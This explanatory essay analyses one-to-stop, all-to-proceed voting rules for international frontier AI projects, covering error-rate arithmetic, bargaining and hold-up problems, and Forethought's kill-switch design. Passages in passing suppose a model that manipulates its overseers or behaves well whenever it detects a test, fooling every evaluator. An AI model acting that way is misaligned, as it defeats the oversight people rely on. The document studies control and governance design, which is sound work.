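# Asymmetric stop-and-proceed rules and deadlock in multilateral AI decisions

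## What a stop-and-proceed rule consists of

An asymmetric stop-and-proceed rule lets fewer members of a group halt an activity than must agree to start, enlarge or resume it. In the pure form, any one member can stop the work, and every member must consent before it goes on. Several proposals for the international control of artificial intelligence contain this kind of rule or a similar one. No group of states is publicly known to run a frontier AI project under such a rule, so what we know about it comes from drafts, theory, and older institutions that decide other matters in a similar way.

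Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Private companies develop most of them, but in a multilateral project several states would pay for the computers, share control of the work and divide the results. Many of their disagreements would be about training runs, the computations that set a model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure a training run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of its arithmetic steps.

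Scaling up means making the next training run larger. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. The proposals collected in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would ban training above thresholds that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate of doubling, this thousandfold difference amounts to about five years of growth.

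The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is an early version of the shared project. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work.) In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs above a set size elsewhere, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. Staff at the facility would abort a run that showed signs of dangerous capabilities. They would begin with models about as capable as those of the time, try to make them provably safe, and only then move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. In *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also argued for MAGIC, innovation likewise goes ahead after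 world leaders and AI experts have determined that it would be safe.

MAGIC's default is fairly clear, in that no larger model is built without proof, but who decides is much less clear. The proposal contains no voting rule and gives no member state a right to halt the work. Hausenloy and colleagues offered it as one possible scenario and left the politics and detailed rules to others. Later designs fill the gap in various ways. For example, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes kill switches for founding members.

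### Votes, vetoes and halts

In a project of five states, a simple majority is three. A supermajority is any higher threshold, commonly two-thirds, which for five states rounds up to four. Unanimity requires all five to vote yes. Consensus, in ordinary diplomatic use, is slightly looser, because a proposal passes if nobody objects, even if some states stay silent. A veto is the power of one member to block a proposal alone. Every member has one under unanimity or consensus, but in the UN Security Council only the five permanent members do. If *k* of *n* members must agree, any *n* − *k* + 1 who refuse can block a proposal. With five states, blocking takes three under a simple majority, two under a two-thirds rule, and one under unanimity.

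Unlike a veto, which acts on a proposal awaiting approval, a halt power stops work already under way, which the members approved earlier and most of them may still want. If one state halts a training run and restarting needs everyone's agreement, that state can also keep the run halted by withholding its consent. This is a reverse veto, one member's power to block the end of a measure already in force.

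### Six choices

A stop-and-proceed rule has to specify who may call a halt, on what grounds, what stops, for how long, who may restart it, and what happens if the members reach no agreement. The slogan "one to stop, all to proceed" does not specify most of these.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives some of the most detailed proposals for how a project could stop itself, though it covers a project run by one government, the US. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could order a halt to a training run, because the people working with the model will probably see trouble first. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The President could also order a halt alone. In a project of several states, the obvious holder of this power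 is each state, but someone would still have to use it on the state's behalf. That could be a head of government, a delegate on the governing board or an engineer posted to the data centre, and they would differ a good deal in speed and motive.

A stop-and-proceed rule also specifies the grounds on which a party may halt. A right to halt for any reason is quick to use, since nobody has to judge whether the halt is justified, but a government could also use it in a dispute over tariffs. A right to halt only for danger needs a test of danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers the related question of when limits on AI should relax, and concludes that a test's accuracy generally trades off against how easily the parties can verify it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is not an encouraging precedent. It lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have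 endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, citing American hostility and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal, but the clause did not keep North Korea in the treaty.

A halt may cover one training run, the deployment of a finished model, or all computing on the project's chips. A narrow stop does less harm if it turns out to be mistaken. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban large training runs but let people go on using existing models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of AI chips that enforce agreed rules in hardware, suggests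 that a veto over the whole industry would be more tolerable if it applied to research chips and spared the chips that run deployed systems, particularly the critical ones.

How long a halt lasts can depend on who ordered it. In the design by Hastings-Woodhouse, the junior employee's halt lasts about an hour. Within that time, staff might have to send a written justification to the internal compliance and risk teams. Within several more hours, a credible concern would go up to the project's board and a senior official. A sunset clause similarly ends a measure after months or years, on a set date, unless the members renew it.

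She would have the board make the final decision on restarting, and suggests requiring a supermajority. The technical team must first present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Drafters of international agreements have thought less about restarting. Finke surveyed a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty because it had achieved its purpose. He also warned that if limits on AI can end only once a particular state has joined a global project, that state gains considerable influence over whether they end at all.

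The last choice is the default, meaning what happens if the members cannot agree. It may matter more than the thresholds, because two arrangements that both require broad agreement can have opposite results when agreement fails. In the American design, the run stays paused if the board cannot reach the supermajority needed to resume it. In Finke's recommended treaty, the limits would last five years, and the parties could then agree to extend them for two more. If they cannot agree on the extension, then on a plain reading the limits lapse.

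### What a veto protects

A veto preserves the default, so whether it slows anything down depends on what the default is.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, governs by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. The treaty forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If one state proposes raising the limit tenfold to allow a larger training run and the other refuses, the limit stays the same and AI advances more slowly than if the proposal had passed. Suppose researchers later learn to get much more capability from the same amount of computation, a trend that Scher and colleagues expect to continue, and the new proposal is to lower the limit tenfold. If the same state refuses again, the limit still stays the same, but AI advances faster than if the proposal had passed.

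Consensus rules and asymmetric stop-and-proceed rules both give a single member great power to block, but consensus treats every change alike, while an asymmetric rule makes tightening easy and loosening hard. An asymmetric rule therefore requires sorting changes by direction, and some decisions are hard to classify. Replacing the software that monitors a model is not clearly a stop or a start, and neither is deploying a model to defend networks under attack.

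### The argument for the asymmetry

The main argument for the asymmetry is that a wrong stop is easier to repair than a wrong start. If members halt a step that was safe, they can look at the evidence again and resume, having lost some time and delayed some benefits. If they go ahead with a step that was dangerous, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AI systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. She suggests simple majorities for decisions the project can reverse and supermajorities for those it may not be able to reverse.

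One member may also see evidence of danger before the others, and having to persuade a majority before stopping could waste critical hours. Hastings-Woodhouse points to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. This example is decent support for letting one person interrupt the work. The pure form of the rule also lets that person decide when work resumes, which the example does not support.

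A weak point in the main argument is that a wrong stop can't always be repaired, depending on what everyone outside the project is doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A shared project with outside rivals would have the same problem, and ending a mistaken halt would not restore the lead lost during it. MAGIC avoided this problem through the assumption that no one else would be allowed to compete. Without that monopoly, the argument looks sound for a pause of days or weeks but much weaker for a pause of years.

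Critics raise three further objections, which need testing against cases. One is deadlock. Members may sincerely disagree, so no proposal reaches its threshold and the default continues even if most of them dislike it. Deadlock becomes more likely as more members have to consent.

Under the pure rule, only stopping is fast, so the complaint about slowness in emergencies applies only when the emergency calls for something else, such as a new safeguard or an urgent change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect agreement on rule changes to take longer with more parties, and the technology may advance before the parties agree.

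The remaining objection is leverage, which means using a halt or a veto to obtain something other than the safety of the step at issue. A state doing this may not fear the training run at all, but hold it up to get money, technology or a concession in an unrelated dispute. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from real alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse has a similar worry about insiders who might sabotage a project under the pretext of safety.

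Aarne and Petrie note that some could welcome this leverage as a way to force a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, or higher safety standards. They also sketch a case for accepting the veto outright, arguing that a technology that affects all of humanity should advance only with the consent of all the major parties.

### Thresholds between one and all

A rule can set thresholds between one member and all of them. In *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics*, Hundt, Schuller and Kacianka (2024) propose a scheme for research and product teams, not states, in which more drastic stops need more votes. More than 33% of a governing committee can pause all or part of a project, and in safety-critical circumstances one person can do so. A full stop takes more than 50%, and winding the project down takes more than 66%. On a committee of nine, these thresholds are three,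 five and six votes. Prospective users and other people the project affects would hold a bare majority of the seats. The percentages are illustrative, and Hundt and colleagues expect organisations to adapt them.

This grading partly answers the leverage objection. One member can interrupt the work and trigger a safety and ethics review, but only a majority can turn the interruption into a stop. Someone still has to decide what counts as safety-critical, and a member who wants concessions will say that everything does. Hundt and colleagues also acknowledge that powerful people in an organisation can easily override a pause. In a company, that person might be the chief executive, while in a project of several states it would probably be whichever government hosts the data centres.

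## How voting thresholds change errors, delay and bargaining power

Suppose nine states share a project that is about to scale up, and each state's evaluators judge separately whether the next step is safe. Each state has a 5% chance of calling a safe step dangerous and a 30% chance of calling a dangerous step safe. These rates are invented, but they let us calculate how often the project as a whole makes the wrong decision when it takes one, two or five objections to stop the step.

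### Wrong stops and wrong starts

Write *a* for the chance that a member raises a false alarm, *b* for the chance that it misses a real danger, and *n* for the number of members. If one objection is enough to stop, a safe step goes ahead only when all *n* members correctly call it safe. Each does so with probability 1 − *a*, and because they judge independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of a wrong stop is the remainder:

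1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

A dangerous step goes ahead only when every member misses the danger, so the chance of a wrong start is:

*b*ⁿ = 0.30⁹ ≈ 0.002%

Nine members who each raise a false alarm on one safe step in twenty would therefore stop more than a third of all safe steps, but they would let through only about one dangerous step in 50,000.

Requiring two objections to stop a step lets steps with exactly one objector go ahead. This lowers the chance of wrongly stopping a safe step by *na*(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹, or about 30 percentage points, and raises the chance of wrongly starting a dangerous one by *n*(1 − *b*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.04 percentage points. Repeating the calculation for higher thresholds gives the following.

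| Objections needed to stop | Votes needed to proceed | Wrong stops, as a share of safe steps | Wrong starts, as a share of dangerous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 37% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 8 | 7.1% | 0.043% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.84% | 0.43% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.064% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 9.9% |

The best row depends on how common dangerous steps are and how much worse a wrong start is than a wrong stop. If 10% of proposed steps are dangerous, requiring one objection instead of two adds about 27 wrong stops per 100 proposals and prevents about 0.004 wrong starts. The stricter rule is therefore better only if a wrong start is more than about 6,500 times as bad as a wrong stop. If a wrong stop delays a step by a month, a wrong start would have to be worse than about 540 years of delay. Requiring two objections is best when a wrong start is between about 150 and 6,500 times as bad as a wrong stop, and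 requiring three is best when it is between about 3 and 150 times as bad.

Someone who thinks a wrong start could end in human extinction will put the ratio far above the break-even value of 6,500 and favour the pure rule, while someone who pictures a bad product launch will put it far below. The break-even ratio also depends on the share of steps that are dangerous. It rises to about 71,500 if only 1% are dangerous and falls to about 720 if half are.

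By the same arithmetic, if exactly one of nine members objects, the chance that the step is dangerous is about 1 in 6,500. This is much lower than the 1 in 10 before the vote, because eight independent all-clears outweigh one alarm. The chance of danger is about 23% with three objectors and 93% with four.

Wrong stops also add up over a series of votes. A project that needs to take five safe steps in a row would pass all five votes about 10% of the time if one objection can stop a step, and 69% of the time if it takes two. Wrong stops become more common as members are added. If one objection is enough, a project of five states would wrongly stop 23% of safe steps, and a project of twenty would wrongly stop 64%.

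Suppose one objection stops a step, but the members may review it afresh up to three times and go ahead if any review is unanimous. A safe step then fails all three reviews only 5% of the time, and a dangerous one passes at least one of them about 0.006% of the time. Both error rates are lower than under a rule that requires two objections to stop a step and allows only one vote. This gives some support to the claim that wrong stops are repairable, but the reviews must be independent. An evaluator who raises a false alarm in one review will often raise it again in the next.

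### The most alarmed member

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones. In a later paper, they studied committees that can set any approval threshold and showed that the best threshold depends on the mix of good and bad projects and the losses from each kind of error. The pure asymmetric rule is a hierarchy in this sense, even though its members are formally equal.

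In a polyarchy of nine, where any one member can go ahead alone, a dangerous step starts unless all nine recognise the danger. If each member independently has a 70% chance of recognising it, the step starts 1 − 0.7⁹ ≈ 96% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group in which each agent can undertake an initiative that affects everyone, and each cares only about the common good. If all of them act on their own judgement, the initiative happens more often than it should, because the agent who most overestimates its value decides for the rest.

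When any member can halt a step, the curse is reversed, and the member who most underestimates the step's value decides. Suppose a step has a true value of +1, and each member's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single member would wrongly think the step harmful 16% of the time. With nine members, at least one would make this mistake 79% of the time, even if none were selfish or careless, and the lowest estimate would on average be about 1.5 below the true value.

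Bostrom and colleagues' remedy is a principle of conformity, under which agents give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone. Someone who wanted to call a halt would ask why eight colleagues saw no reason to stop. This is good advice when everyone has judged the same evidence differently, but bad advice for an engineer who has read a log that nobody else has opened, because the others gave their approval without knowing what was in it.

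The principle has critics even in its original setting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. The same defence could apply to a state that halts a project against the wishes of eight others, but it could also apply to a state that launches one.

### Shared blind spots

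All of these figures assume that members make mistakes independently. The 0.002% is 30% raised to the ninth power, a calculation that is valid only if one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. States in one project would probably run many of the same tests, hire from the same small pool of evaluators, and examine the same model. If the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, it may mislead all nine members.

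Suppose that 10% of dangerous steps contain a hazard that no member's tests can detect, and that each member independently misses 22% of the others. Each member still misses 30% of dangerous steps overall. If one objection is enough to stop a step, wrong starts rise from 0.002% to 10%. If five are required, wrong starts are 12.7%. Moving from a simple majority to unanimity therefore cuts wrong starts by only about a fifth, compared with a factor of about 5,000 when members' misses were fully independent. If false alarms remain independent, unanimity still produces 37% wrong stops, so the project has just as many wrong stops for a much smaller reduction in wrong starts.

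At the extreme, all nine voters rely on a single evaluator and so vote the same way. The rate of wrong stops is then 5% and the rate of wrong starts 30% under any threshold.

But shared blind spots can also make a lone objection much more valuable. If one of the nine members develops a different kind of test that catches 70% of the hazards the others cannot see, wrong starts fall from 10% to about 3%, but only if that member's objection is enough to stop the step. When this member objects alone, the chance of danger is about 19%, rather than 1 in 6,500. The case for letting one member stop the work is therefore strongest when at least one member looks for danger in a way the others do not. A project could encourage this by paying for several separate evaluation methods.

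Unanimous agreement can also be suspicious. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom all the judges voted to convict. In standard models, each additional vote to convict is further evidence of guilt. But if someone may have taken control of the court, a unanimous vote could mean either that the evidence is overwhelming or that the judges are no longer independent, and a little dissent is a sign that they still are. Nine approvals from states that depend on one powerful partner for their chips would deserve similar doubt.

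### Members who think about when their votes matter

So far, each member has reported what its evaluators found. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this may not be rational under unanimity, even for people who all want the correct outcome. They modeled a jury that must be unanimous to convict. In the AI project, approving a step corresponds to voting to convict, and a wrong start corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

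A member whose evaluators report danger may still do better by approving. Its objection changes the outcome only if the other eight members approve, since otherwise another member is already stopping the step. If the other eight approve, their evaluators probably found nothing, so this member's alarm is probably false. But if every member reasons this way, approvals become less informative, which weakens the case for approving anyway. In equilibrium, members whose evaluators report danger approve some of the time and object the rest.

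The nine-member example shows how much this could matter. Suppose all members think a wrong start is 300 times as costly as a wrong stop, and let *s* be the chance that a member who sees danger approves anyway. Such a member is indifferent between objecting and approving when the expected cost of stopping a safe step equals the expected cost of starting a dangerous one:

0.9 × 0.05 × (0.95 + 0.05*s*)⁸ = 300 × 0.1 × 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7*s*)⁸

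The solution is *s* ≈ 0.21. Wrong starts rise from 0.002% to about 0.07%, while wrong stops fall only to about 30%. If stopping took two objections, members with these priorities would have no reason to vote against their evidence, and the error rates would be those in the table, 0.043% for wrong starts and 7.1% for wrong stops. Unanimity would therefore produce more of both errors, although it is meant to prevent wrong starts. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent defendant can grow with the size of the jury. In the nine-member example, the problem disappears once members put the cost ratio above 6,500, because a member whose evidence favors stopping should then object even if everyone else's evidence favors proceeding.

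*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) replies that real juries differ from the model because a jury that cannot agree usually produces a mistrial, not an acquittal, and because jurors talk before they vote. With either feature, honest voting is an equilibrium under some conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. A project that holds a fresh review after each failed vote is a little like a court that allows a retrial, while one that stays halted is closer to the original model.

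Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory with groups of three or six people. Each group had to work out which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately drew one ball, whose colour matched the jar 70% of the time, and then voted. In some sessions, the group took a straw poll first. The experiment compared majority rule with a rule that required a unanimous vote for one of the answers, which was the equivalent of a conviction.

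Under unanimity and without a straw poll, the theory predicts that people whose ball suggests innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The subjects did so about 36% and 48% of the time, which is evidence that people do vote strategically. Yet the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, contrary to the theory. This is partly because people make mistakes, and under unanimity a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. Mistakes of this kind would also make an AI project safer, but they would cause more wrong stops.

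In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests and whether they decided by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, roughly as theory predicts. When members could talk before voting, the differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. If this carried over to states, the exact threshold would matter less than whether members shared their evidence before voting.

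The laboratory results might not carry over very well to governments. Students lose nothing by revealing the colour of a ball, but a government that explains how it detected a danger may give away intelligence sources or technical secrets. Unanimity also seems to promote discussion less well than some people have thought, according to Feddersen in Chen (2002), *Judging the Jury Vote*.

In another experiment, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that majority rule with a separate veto option did better than unanimity, as theory predicts. Under unanimity, every no vote is a veto, so a member with mild doubts must either block the decision or hide those doubts. A separate veto lets that member vote no, leave the outcome to the majority, and save the veto for strong evidence. In a project of nine states, any member could still halt a step alone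 by using its veto, and five ordinary no votes would also stop it.

### How long agreement takes

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described two costs of a voting rule. External costs are the harms a person expects from decisions that others make against their wishes. They fall as the threshold rises and reach zero at unanimity, where no decision can pass against anyone's wishes. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the threshold, especially near unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock argued that the best rule minimises the sum of the two, so the best threshold varies with the kind of decision and is higher when a decision could do great harm to those who lose the vote.

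An asymmetric rule applies the same reasoning separately to stopping and to proceeding. Its supporters think proceeding imposes large external costs and stopping imposes small ones. But a state that has spent much of its budget on the project, or is waiting for a medical breakthrough from it, may not think the external costs of stopping are small.

A simple model shows how quickly the time to reach a decision can grow. Suppose the nine members respond independently, each after a random time with mean *T*, and that the chance of a response tomorrow is the same however long a member has already taken. (Statisticians call this an exponential distribution.) With nine members who might respond, the first response comes nine times as fast as any particular member's, after *T*/9 on average. The wait for the next of the remaining eight is *T*/8, then *T*/7, and so on. The last member responds after:

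*T*(1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2.83*T*

If *T* is ten days, any one of the nine members can halt the work after about a day, while collecting all nine approvals takes 28 days, roughly 25 times as long. Collecting seven approvals takes 13 days, and collecting five takes between seven and eight. More than a third of the 28 days is spent waiting for the slowest member alone.

The 28-day estimate applies only if every member eventually says yes, because one firm refusal makes the wait endless. The estimate also depends on members being equally quick, but one state may need a parliamentary vote while another needs only a telephone call. If all nine are waiting for the same laboratory report, the gap between the first and last answers may shrink to hours.

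*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, models a committee that can keep collecting information until enough members vote for one of two options. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while majority rule makes it easier for impatient members to end the inquiry early. This supports a high proceed threshold for a training run that could wait a month. The argument is weaker when the project urgently needs a new safeguard.

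### Leverage and the hold-up problem

The calculations so far assume that every member has honest motives. If each also has a 2% chance of objecting to a given step for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute, the chance that at least one of the nine does so is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. Together with honest false alarms, these objections would stop about 47% of safe steps. If stopping a step took two objections and members acted independently, unrelated motives alone would stop only 1.3%. But states do not always act independently, and a state that needs a second objector can offer another state something in return for its objection.

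The 2% is also unlikely to stay fixed. Under the pure rule, any member can always force a halt alone, which gives it more bargaining power than one vote in a majority would. Economists call this danger a hold-up problem, in which one party invests money in something that is useful only with another party's cooperation, and the other party then demands better terms.

If the nine states have already built a data centre, and the next training run is worth $3 billion to each of them, one state can refuse its consent until the others pay. The other eight would gain $24 billion from the run and cannot recover what they spent on the data centre, so in principle they would pay almost $24 billion to go ahead. But each of the eight can make the same threat, and their combined demands can easily exceed what the run is worth. Governments that foresee this hold-up problem may invest less at the outset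 or build their own facilities, so it can do damage even if no state ever carries out a threat.

Theory suggests that unequal veto rights produce very unequal bargains. *Voting And Vetoing* (Winter, 1994) analysed committees in which some members have a veto and others only a vote, and found that in equilibrium the members without a veto get nothing. The committee needs every veto holder's consent, but ordinary members can replace one another, so they compete to accept less. Winter also examined limiting this power by setting deadlines or adding members without vetoes. A deadline could help by preventing veto holders from waiting for a better offer.

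*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which committees of people had to agree how to divide a sum of money. According to Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, the sum shrank by 50% after each failed proposal in urgent committees and by 5% in non-urgent ones. After three failures, an urgent committee would have 12.5% of its money left, and a non-urgent one about 86%.

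In an experiment where committees divided small sums of money, those with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. Members without a veto were substantially more willing to compromise than veto players, and the presence of a veto player also gave more power to whoever was proposing the split. This is fairly good evidence that a veto delays decisions and shifts bargaining power even when the stakes are small. It is weaker evidence about the pure stop-and-proceed rule, in which every member has a veto and none can be left out of the deal.

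When every member has a veto, bargaining power depends mostly on how much each would lose if they failed to agree and the shared project stood idle. A state with a strong AI programme of its own would lose little and might even gain, while a state that had put its whole AI budget into the project would lose a great deal. Equal rights to halt the project can therefore give members quite unequal leverage, and the state that needs the project least may have the most.

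Payments between members might also help the project go ahead. Anesi and Bowen's *Policy Experimentation in Committees* models a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. If members cannot redistribute the gains, the outcome is generally inefficient. If no member has a veto, even a small amount of redistribution makes the best possible experimentation achievable under any voting rule. If some members have vetoes, the amount must be sufficiently large, presumably because each of them has to benefit. This favours agreeing on how to divide the benefits of a shared AI project before building anything, when no state can yet obstruct a finished data centre.

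## A joint AGI project with a kill switch for each founding member

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a project whose members would divide ownership before building anything. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four states essential to the supply of AI chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies, pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen, and ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries, including China, could join later. Forethought calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

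The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Non-founding countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies would not vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what goals and rules the developers train the model to follow, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights (its parameters).

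As physical safeguards, the proposal would also put half of the data centres in the US and the rest in other founding states, and give the leaders of every founding state access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them takes two-thirds of the founders.

### Who could stop the work

The voting rules give the eight smaller founders no way to stop a training run. Forethought does not list starting, enlarging or pausing a run among the major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably settle all three. With 52% of the votes, the US could scale up over everyone else's objections. It could also block a pause, because the other founders and all the outside shareholders together would have only 48%. This is strange, since Forethought wants the project to have a monopoly partly so that it can slow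 down at dangerous moments.

A responsible scaling policy could fill the gap. This is a developer's commitment to have certain safeguards in place before it trains or deploys more capable models. Forethought wants the project to adopt one by a two-thirds vote, but does not specify what it should contain.

Without such a policy, the kill switches are the only way for a smaller founder to stop a run. Their only purpose in Forethought's proposal is to guard against defection by the US, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Forethought sets no rule on whether a leader may use a switch because a model looks dangerous, or on who may restart the machines afterwards. It also does not specify whether one leader could shut down every data centre or only those in their own country. But at least some of the allies must be able to use their switches without American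 cooperation, because the switches would otherwise be useless against the US.

If each founder can use its kill switch alone, any of the nine could stop a training run, but starting one would require only the US to agree. This is asymmetric, but the pure rule would also require the other eight to consent before a run starts.

Whether the project could restart would depend on how the switch worked. If it only cut the power, technicians in an American data centre could restore it, and the US has enough votes to tell them to. If the machines stayed off until the founder that stopped them entered a code, that founder would have a reverse veto. If the switch destroyed the chips, nobody could restart them, and a mistaken stop would be very expensive.

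The US might well refuse to give eight other governments a switch for its data centres. The researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version, in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its share if others broke the agreement. If the fractions followed the founders' equity, and the eight smaller founders had equal shares, each of the eight would own about 2.8% of the chips. Destroying that share would punish the US slightly but not stop the project. All eight together could destroy about 22%.

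Splitting the key to the encrypted weights would protect against a narrower danger, that one founder or a small group decrypts them without the others' agreement. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, encodes the key as a point on a curve and gives each founder a different point on it. For a six-of-nine rule, the curve is a polynomial of degree five. Any six founders' points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five give no information about the key. The US would therefore need five other founders to decrypt the weights, and any four founders could prevent it by refusing. Six of the other founders could also decrypt the weights without the US.

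Splitting the weights would help if someone seized a stored copy, but developers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. Once six founders have approved decryption, there is a working copy in the data centres, and a government that seized a data centre might be able to take it. The split weights would then offer little protection, and the founders would have to rely on the kill switches.

### Counting the votes

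How far the two-thirds rule constrains the US depends on whose equity carries votes. Companies might buy much of the 23% that is for sale, and the shares they bought would carry no votes. It is unclear whether the 10% reserved for countries that stay out of frontier training would carry any. The table shows four possibilities.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Additional equity the US needs to reach two-thirds |
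|---|---|---|
| The founders' 67% only | 78% | None |
| The founders' 67% and the reserved 10% | 68% | None |
| The founders' 67% and the 23% for sale, if countries buy all of it | 58% | 8 points |
| All 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |

If all equity votes, the founders together have 67%, which is just enough to pass a major decision on their own. If one of them votes no, the others will probably need outside support. But the US alone has at least two-thirds of the vote whenever the voting equity totals 78% or less, since 52 is two-thirds of 78. This includes the case where only the founders vote. The project would start with the US in this position, because it would sell the 23% in stages.

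The real constraint on the US is then the number of founders that agree. The US needs five of its eight allies to support a major decision, so any four can block one. However, the plain-English draft treaty at the end of Forethought's proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. It omits the condition about founders, the kill switches and the encrypted weights.

The omission may be an oversight, but under the draft as written the US could make every major decision alone until other countries had bought enough equity. Those decisions include amending the treaty, so the US could remove any protections its allies had negotiated.

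### A disputed deployment

Suppose the project has finished a new model. The US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand want to deploy it. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany want three more months of tests. Suppose also that the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, with just under 1.9% each.

The five supporters have 59.5% of the equity. Under the draft treaty, they win if only founders vote, because they then have 89% of the votes, far more than two-thirds. If all equity votes, they need another 7.2 points from outside shareholders to win. Under the main proposal they lose either way, because only five of the nine founders agree.

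Suppose Germany changes its mind after the US promises extra monitoring. Six founders now agree, so that condition is met. If only founders vote, the deployment goes ahead. If all shareholders vote, the six have 61.4% and still need 5.3 percentage points from outside shareholders. A country that had bought 6% could supply them and ask for something in return. If that country were China, the deployment could depend on a state that the founders deliberately left out of their group.

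Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have lost the vote but still have their switches, and they may shut down the data centres anyway if they think the model is dangerous enough. This would also interrupt everything else that runs there, including older models that people already depend on. The US could call the shutdown a breach of the agreement, since the switches are meant for stopping a takeover, and the three could answer that no rule forbids it. A majority would favour restarting, but whether the machines restarted would depend on how the switches worked.

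The founders could avoid some of this by writing down, before they build anything, whether a leader may use a switch for safety and how long the shutdown lasts. They would also have to define deployment, because a project might keep a new model from the public but use it internally to design the next one, which could be more dangerous than releasing it.

### Intelsat and its sixty-day rule

Forethought based its design on Intelsat, which the US, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The interim treaty gave each member votes equal to its percentage of the investment (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). The US had 61.0 votes, the UK 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5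 between them. Smaller European members held the rest, which brought Europe's total to 30.5.

Members had to try for unanimity first. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters, so the US could decide them alone. For fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which meant a total of at least 73.5. The US could therefore block these decisions, but it needed some European support to pass them, because Canada, Australia and Japan could add only 8.5.

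A united Europe could therefore have blocked these decisions, and the Europeans were fairly united. In March 1964, *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* described a dispute over how to negotiate the treaty. Comsat, the private company Congress had created to represent the US, wanted to deal with countries one at a time, but the European governments insisted on negotiating together.

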